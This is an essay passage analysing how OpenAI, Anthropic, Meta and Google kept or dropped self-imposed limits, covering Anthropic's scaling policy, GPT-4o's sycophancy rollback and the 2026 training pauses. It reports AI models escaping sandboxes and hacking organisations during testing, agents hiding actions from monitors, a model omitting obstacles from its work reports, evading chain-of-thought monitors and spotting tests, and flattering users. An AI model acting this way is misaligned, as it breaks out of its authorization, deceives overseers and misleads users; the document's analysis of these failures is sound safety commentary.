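*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's new statement of its principles, was published in April 2026 and lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop competing is not among them. Altman instead expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than the old clause because it could apply to any rival and to governments. But it doesn't specify what would trigger such cooperation, and it is Altman's expectation rather than a commitment by OpenAI.

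OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the old promise. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, and WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* lists the use of the charter's principles among the conditions that Delaware set. But the clause seems hard to enforce, because so much of it depends on OpenAI's own judgement.

The clause's disappearance from the new principles may also have a more sympathetic explanation. The clause makes most sense if one project is clearly about to win. With several companies a few months apart, OpenAI might have to help one rival while the others kept racing. Close competition therefore makes the clause harder to use, as well as making a race dangerous. Altman made a similar point in 2025 about the cap on returns, which he thought had suited a time when one AGI project looked likely to dominate.

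Altman warns in the same document that OpenAI will change its positions as it learns, and he promises to be open about when and why. That is honest, but it gives rivals little assurance that OpenAI will keep its current rules.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act on its own. For each level, Anthropic set out safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It promised to test its models regularly as it scaled them up, and to pause training more powerful ones if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

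Anthropic's promise to pause was more specific than OpenAI's charter because its trigger was something Anthropic could test in its own models, whereas OpenAI's depended on guessing how close somebody else was to AGI. But Anthropic also ran the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy with its board's approval.

The promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI recklessly enough to threaten a global catastrophe. A revision in October 2024 went further and would let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would also have to admit publicly how high that risk was and press the American government to act.

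Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made that exception much more central. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also relies more on public disclosure, through a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out Anthropic's plans and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

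Anthropic argues that pausing while others continue may not make anyone safer, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and a company that had dropped out could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This familiar argument against slowing down alone is reasonable if rivals would in fact carry on. The condition about a lead also makes sense in the race models, but it may seldom apply when the leading American companies are so close together. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

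Critics answer that a promise was never a constraint if the company drops it once it starts to bind. It was already clear in 2023 that Anthropic's competitors might not pause. If competition was a good reason to abandon the promise in 2026, it was also a good reason not to make it. Anthropic can reply that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's, although the British government had also been asking companies for such policies. But no law required every developer to pause, so the promise applied only to Anthropic.

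The critics' answer is a little too sweeping, because the policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the level 3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The prospect of having to pause gave its staff a strong reason to get those safeguards ready. But this part of the promise was easier to keep, since Anthropic could comply and still release the model. It never announced a halt to training under the old rules.

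Anthropic was presumably already working on Claude Mythos Preview when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, since it announced the model six weeks later. Outsiders can't tell whether the old rules would have stopped that work. If they would have, the critics are right about the timing. If not, Anthropic gave up the promise before having to act on it, which is less cynical but doesn't show that the company would have kept the promise.

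The critics have a better case about rivals. A public promise can build the trust competitors need to slow down together. After the revision, competitors have less reason to rely on the next promise, from Anthropic or anyone else. Anthropic can still choose to hold back, as it did with Mythos Preview in April and with its next pretraining run in November, but competitors can't plan around a decision it hasn't made yet.

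### Staff, investors, customers and rivals

Pressure from staff was the main reason OpenAI brought Sam Altman back in 2023. Investors had been pressing for his return since Saturday without success, and the deal to reinstate him came the day after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's offer of jobs mattered because it gave them somewhere to go. More than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic during the crisis, which must have worried investors, but there is no sign that it changed the directors' minds.

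Investors seem to have mattered most in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, since they could reportedly take their money back if the structure stayed as it was. They didn't get everything they wanted, because the attorneys general could object. Anthropic attributed its own change to rivals, and no staff revolt forced it. But its investors may have wanted the change too. A company that depends on their money has good reason to stay at the frontier whatever its rivals do, and blaming rivals sounds better than citing investors.

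These pressures overlap. Staff could threaten to leave OpenAI because other companies wanted them, and investors care about falling behind because customers can switch. If no other company had been able to build frontier models, the OpenAI employees' threat and Anthropic's excuse would both have been much weaker.

Staff can also push a company toward caution. If Anthropic's recruits care about responsible practices as much as Amodei claims, they might revolt if the company became too reckless. That threat would give a promise to pause some force even without a law. But employees who own shares lose money if their company falls far behind, so their support for a long pause could fade as it got more expensive.

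The conditions that Delaware and California set in 2025 differ from the other rules here because OpenAI agreed to them with outside parties. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with the state, and OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance. OpenAI's employees can't make an attorney general give way by threatening to work for Microsoft. Still, the attorneys general may be timid or slow, and they have no say over Anthropic's scaling policy.

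## How users changed a model's behaviour: GPT-4o in 2025

Customers played little part in the fights over OpenAI's board and Anthropic's promise to pause, but they have more influence on how models behave. In April 2025 OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users to help train a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users who missed it. Both episodes are relevant to Barnett's claim that markets will do much to shape AI systems' values.

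### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such ratings can enter training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers by combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour) and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and decides how much each one counts.

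A rating records how someone felt just after reading an answer. If a man asks whether he should quit his job to sell homemade candles, he may well give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up. He won't know for months whether the advice was good, and by then he is unlikely to change his rating. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system sycophancy. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 paper in which Anthropic found sycophancy to be common among AI assistants, probably in part because the people who judge answers tend to prefer flattering ones.

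An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.7 + 0.1w, so the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.25. A developer who raises w from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore makes training favour the flattering answer, even though quality still has most of the weight.

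### The April update

OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in April resembles this example. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures.

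Before the release, staff ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But no test specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

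The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model to see how it behaves. Some thought the updated model felt "slightly off", and some were worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because a few testers were uneasy, even though its metrics looked good. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

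The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

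Users helped end the problem as well as cause it. OpenAI watched their feedback, among other things, that weekend and thanked the people who had spoken up. Users could play both roles because someone can enjoy a single compliment and still dislike a model that constantly gives them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what people wrote about ChatGPT's flattery, quotes a user who found it annoying and could no longer trust the model's evaluations. Others welcomed the validation, and many used ChatGPT as a kind of accessible therapy.

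The rollback was also unusually easy because OpenAI hosted the model, still had the old version and lost no important capability by going back to it. We can't tell whether the company would have acted as quickly if the flattering version had been attracting subscribers for six months.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials went well. It also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. These are again rules a developer sets for itself, but they are much easier to keep than a promise to pause.

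### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

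The protest was small compared with ChatGPT's audience. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collected every public English-language post on X with the hashtag between 6 and 14 August, a period that covers both the first reaction and OpenAI's change of policy. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts. One hashtag on one site misses a lot of complaints, but a fairly small group seems to have changed OpenAI's mind in about a week. Some of them were paying customers, which probably helped.

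Users were also angry about how OpenAI had treated them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and roughly as many described people's experiences with GPT-4o. Another 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. A company could address some of these complaints by giving users more notice, without changing its models.

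OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI said this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had personality changes and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes also affected people who had never heard of the protest.

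On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company argued that GPT-4o's successors now had the improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the remaining demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, and the many people on free accounts couldn't choose it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million by February, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

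Some users panicked and tried to recreate GPT-4o for themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The protest of August 2025 had kept the model in ChatGPT for about six months, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available through the API, the service that lets programmers build OpenAI's models into their own software.

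*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considered users' attachment to GPT-4o itself a safety problem, because people may oppose the removal of a model that is very good at responding to their emotions. This could happen without GPT-4o aiming for it. If users grow attached to a model, its developer will find it harder to withdraw the model, even for a good reason.

### Do people prefer flattery?

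OpenAI's A/B test suggested that people liked a more flattering model, but the company didn't publish the results. Several controlled experiments have since tested whether people do.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and for the other half they instructed it to do the opposite (wording from an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People who got the flattering model rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were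 also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The comparison is a little lopsided, since the alternative was a chatbot that condemned its users, and most people would probably prefer a slightly dishonest one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval.

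In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged their views, and then choose which one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from random choice. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

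Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people considered a more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Participants were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The experiment gave 1,510 Americans a range of decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and let them consult a chatbot about some of them. One version was about as flattering as ordinary commercial models, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. For the more flattering version, the share was 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery over time.

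These results can all be true. People may like the amount of flattery they already get and dislike much more of it, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their finding. The topics also differed, and someone upset about a quarrel with a friend probably wants more sympathy than someone pricing a lottery ticket. It is harder to explain why OpenAI's test users liked the April update if it was much more flattering than most people want. Perhaps the test measured the wrong things, as OpenAI suspects.

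The experiments also cast some doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should reduce flattery if people get tired of it. But when Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, those with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it and kept rating it as more helpful than the others. They were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Three weeks isn't very long, but the results suggest that users may take a long time to lose interest in flattery.

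People may not notice when a chatbot flatters them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, who regarded flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Buyers can't easily reward a company for avoiding flattery if they don't recognise it.

### Demand and the developer's choice

Someone who thinks that demand controls AI can point out that OpenAI trained a model that didn't behave as its published rules said it should, and released it because users in a trial liked it. Four months later the company changed its plans again to satisfy a small group of subscribers, then made its next models more to their taste. In this view, OpenAI builds the model that users rate highly, even when it differs from the one its rules describe.

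But no customer had demanded that OpenAI use ratings as a reward signal, and there is no sign that a rival forced it to. If the company had listened to its testers, it would probably never have released the April version. No other company could put a more flattering model in ChatGPT, so OpenAI's choice almost entirely determined how its model behaved. A developer has much less influence when it withholds a capability that a rival will soon have too.

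In August the users' influence was more obvious, but OpenAI could probably still have refused them. It would have lost some subscribers and a good deal of goodwill, but most of the demand had gone by January anyway. The company gave in because it had little to lose by doing so. That is weaker evidence for the power of markets than if it had given in to survive. A developer that ignored what most of its users liked, year after year, would be in more trouble.

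OpenAI also had some choice in how to satisfy users' wishes. In another experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied whether answers were warm or machine-like and whether they were flattering. Flattering content had a large effect on whether people thought they were in the right, but a warm tone had no significant effect. A developer can therefore give people much of the friendliness they missed in GPT-4o without telling them that they are always right.

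Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will get developers to do this, and want regulators to consider requiring tests for sycophancy before release. OpenAI has instead given users more control over ChatGPT's tone. That suits people who hate flattery and know how to turn it down, but the people who most need a frank answer may choose the friendliest setting. OpenAI still decides how friendly that setting can be, and whether ChatGPT warns the man with the candles as well as encouraging him.

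## The training pauses of August to December 2026

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o in a day and lose almost nothing. In the second half of 2026, after AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, OpenAI and Anthropic held back things that mattered more to them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had got into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta blamed a misconfigured security test, run by the start-up Irregular, for letting its Muse model onto the internet, where it hacked another company. On 18 September, and only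 after The Wall Street Journal had asked, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords. All these hacks happened during testing, so withholding the models from the public would not have prevented them.

### OpenAI's first pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. It used the time to harden its research environments and monitor its models more closely. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about alignment before the largest run started, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

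*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the decision to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed-off environment used for testing. OpenAI also cited the early findings about Astra's hacking skills. Sam Altman said the company was keeping a commitment to step in when its models' abilities began to outpace its safety work. If that is right, a rule OpenAI had set for itself made it lose some training time. No one can show that Anthropic's old promise to pause did the same. But OpenAI's rule was vague, and the company alone decided when it applied.

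PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI wrote it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The past tense suggests that the two weeks were over, or nearly over, before the public heard about them. A rival that wanted to match the pause could therefore only have matched the hold on the big run. OpenAI ended that hold on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

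### Eleven days in September

The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, so the pause must have begun around 20 September.

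Some work probably carried on. OpenAI's statement about the restart mentions reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, but not pretraining, so pretraining may never have stopped. There is also no sign that customers lost access to GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI used the pause to attack its own defences. It set teams of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that a lot of web software relies on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. OpenAI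 repaired the flaws it found and barred the models from the internet when training restarted. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed part of OpenAI's system in a pilot earlier in the year and reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

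OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Until then, competitors had no public confirmation that OpenAI was training again. OpenAI now argues that a company that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same, and its rivals had that problem with OpenAI in October.

Counting all 11 days as restraint would be generous. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and carrying on as before would risk lawsuits and angry customers. It had good reason to stop and make repairs even if it cared only about its business. A better test of restraint is what a company does when nothing has gone wrong, or when the repairs are finished and the product still isn't good enough.

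### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that test. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have been released, but they received a later model.

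It is less clear that the new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better behaved. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the safety documentation that OpenAI published with it. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects alignment to become harder and tests more misleading as models improve.

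These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. GPT-6.1 may have been worse than both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. If so, the delay kept a less trustworthy model from customers. But the delay did not stop OpenAI from advancing the frontier. Less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI put out GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has released that meets its "high" threshold for AI self-improvement.

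### Anthropic's summer pause and November delay

Anthropic's first pause got less attention. The company disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, for several weeks. It kept releasing models in the autumn, including new versions of Mythos and Fable.

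On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. OpenAI's pauses had followed accidents, but Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei said neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted this delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment. The company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

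Anthropic's staff changes may slow it down more than the late start does. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If those people had spent the six weeks improving the training recipe instead, the late start might have set Anthropic back very little, because the better recipe would have made up for some of the lost time. The company also says it now assesses whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training, which could mean giving up some of the gains.

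Some of this work also protects Anthropic's business. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it is moving its most sensitive work to restricted computing clusters. Anyone who stole the next Claude's parameters would have a copy of the company's main product. A business with no interest in safety might have wanted some of the same repairs before training such a valuable model, but it would probably have tried to make them without delaying the run.

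The 14-day wait before a new frontier model is allowed to help build its successors is a trial, according to Mynavi News, and Amodei regards it as a first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The law he proposed the same day would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic can keep using the previous Claude during the wait, which limits how much the wait slows its research. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, and the older version can go on writing it. If Anthropic finished four such models a year, the rule would apply on 56 days, or 15% of the year, and on those days Anthropic would lose only the difference between what the new model and the old one can do for its research. That difference is probably small for most updates, but it would be large if each model were a much better AI researcher than the last, which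 is what Amodei is worried about.

Customers will notice the hold on general releases first. Anthropic won't release new frontier models to everyone until it is better at flagging misuse, and that condition has no obvious end date. It imposed the hold after releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so it has recent models to sell in the meantime and gives up less than if it had stopped before those releases. Even so, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as describing "costly delays" in launching models, both internally and commercially.

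Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover he was wrong. Six weeks of extra safety work is useful whether or not Amodei is right, but it's much easier to promise than an indefinite stop.

### What Meta and Google did meanwhile

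PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's caution in August with Meta, which was speeding up. On 10 August, five days after disclosing that Muse had hacked another company, Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. But by mid-September, according to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was saying that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He still implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta had its own security failure to deal with, and there is no sign that it was following OpenAI's example.

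Google had also had a security failure, but no comparable pause there is known. Google announced Argon, the first of its Gemini 4 models, on 30 September, a day before OpenAI resumed training. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in the family by 18 November, about seven weeks later, when Google launched Gemini 4 Neon. In September Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, had described the company as "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei wants to slow.

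Google would probably have released much the same models in the autumn whatever OpenAI did. Companies prepare a major release months in advance, and Google must have trained at least the earlier models before it knew how long OpenAI would stop. The launches show that Google didn't slow down, but not that it sped up to exploit its rivals' restraint.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the firms most likely to have slowed in response to a rival, since each could have been reacting to the other. Anthropic announced its delay two months after OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits within hours of Amodei's essay. But both companies attribute their decisions to the state of their own safety work. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days and ended long before Anthropic acted, so Anthropic wasn't joining a slowdown in progress. As of early December, no other leading developer appears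 to have matched Anthropic's delay.

### What restraint cost

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause did real harm to OpenAI's competitive position. They are best placed to know, but they were also arguing that developers should accept limits together, and that argument is stronger if a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Their claim would be more useful with a figure, such as the number of customers lost or the length of the delay to the next model.

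Amodei makes a similar claim about Anthropic, writing that it has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to keep to its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but thinks that at other times it doesn't, and that it sometimes has little choice.

Share prices provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had fallen by 35%, to about $1.3 trillion, by the end of the month. The delay can't explain most of that drop, because Anthropic only announced it on 30 November. AI shares in general had also been falling.

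Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $60 billion to its value. But in the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude was speeding up the work. Investors noticed, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Some buyers of Anthropic's shares may have been impressed by what Claude could do and indifferent to the delay, or even mildly annoyed by it.

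OpenAI isn't publicly traded and has put off its listing until 2027. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, had reported a target of about $1.4 trillion in late September, so the valuation may have fallen by about a tenth in the weeks after the pause. It seems unlikely that an 11-day pause caused a $150 billion drop, and the general fall in AI shares is again enough to explain it.

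The November rankings suggest that Anthropic faced strong competition before its delay could have affected its products. Google said that Gemini 4 Neon came first in a ranking of coding agents by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also promises better results from shorter outputs, which cost customers less because developers charge by the amount of text a model produces. Both companies chose which results to advertise, so their claims don't show who was ahead overall.

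The rankings affect how much Anthropic's delay could matter to everyone else. If Anthropic is only level with Google and OpenAI, or slightly behind, the delay may hardly make the public wait, though it could still hurt Anthropic a lot.

On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many companies' models, spending on Google's models reportedly overtook spending on Anthropic's for one day in the autumn. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that customers left a cautious company for a faster one, but it is weak.

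### Why the market figures prove so little

Price is the most obvious problem. Gemini 4 Neon reportedly cost less per task as well as scoring higher, so programmers had a reason to switch even if every company had been equally cautious, and the lower price may be the whole reason they did. The lower price also means that a change in spending can understate how much work has moved. If Neon does a task for half the price, a customer who moves all their work from Anthropic to Google spends half as much as before.

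OpenRouter is also a small and probably unrepresentative part of the market. Its customers can change models easily, and many will try a new one for a day. A bank that has spent months connecting Claude to its systems can't switch so easily. OpenRouter's figures should show a change in demand early, but they may also show changes that never affect most of Anthropic's revenue.

Different kinds of restraint affect customers at different times. Even if Anthropic had started its pretraining run on schedule in November, it would have had no finished model to sell by the end of that month. The table gives rough estimates of when each step could first affect what customers can buy.

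| Step | Length | What stopped | When customers could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | Reinforcement learning for upcoming models | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI's largest run | On hold until 28 August | Reinforcement learning | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Late 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Replaced on 17 November | One release | October 2026 |
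| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Autumn 2026 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | The start of the next large run | Spring 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's hold on general release | Until it flags misuse better | New frontier models for the public | From December 2026 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 days for each model covered | Use of the new model to make successors more capable | Hard to see from outside |

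The November figures could therefore reflect OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's quieter summer pause, but not the delay that got the most attention. OpenAI's results are mildly encouraging for a company considering a short pause. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice and shelved a model, and still released a competitive one in mid-November. We can't tell what it would have released if it had never stopped.

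### Data that could settle it in 2027

Anthropic's accounts should help most. A listed company must report its results every quarter, so outsiders will be able to see whether its revenue growth slows during the release hold and whether Google's and OpenAI's sales speed up. The comparison will need to allow for price cuts and for rival models that happen to be better. Long contracts will also delay any effect on revenue, because a large customer that decides to leave in January may keep paying until the autumn. The number of customers who renew, if Anthropic reports it, would be more informative than total revenue.

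A second source is independent testing over time. If testers gave each company's best model the same tasks every month, they could estimate how far Anthropic was behind or ahead before its delay, and again a few months after its next model should have appeared. If rivals can advance fully without Anthropic, its position should slip by about six weeks. If they depend heavily on following it, they should slow down too, and the gap should change less. The second result would mean that one developer's restraint had slowed the whole frontier, which determinists say can't happen. But companies release models irregularly, and a six-week difference could easily be due to one unusually good or bad model.

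OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures, which measure how well its models predict text, although competitors could learn from them. Perplexity mostly tracks pretraining, which OpenAI may not have stopped, and it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a flat stretch after September might not reflect the pause. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and that Jakub Pachocki admits they are hard to compare between companies. The figures could show that OpenAI's pretraining had slowed, but not why, or whether a rival had gained from it.

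The most useful evidence is inside the companies. Nobody outside Anthropic knows when it had intended to release the model it will now start training in January, so outsiders can't tell how late that model is. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic could compare the original schedule with the actual one and count how many of the six weeks the company later made up. They could also check whether the run had already been delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or a bug in the data, before anyone called the delay a safety measure.

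## Whether Chinese developers would fill the gap

If Anthropic's next model comes out late, customers who want something better can go to OpenAI or Google. Chinese developers matter more if every leading American company slows down, by agreement or by law. The nearest rivals would then be companies like Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which an American law can't require to stop. How much time a slowdown could gain depends on how far behind they are, and on whether they could keep up their pace without leading American models to follow.

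### The case that China would catch up

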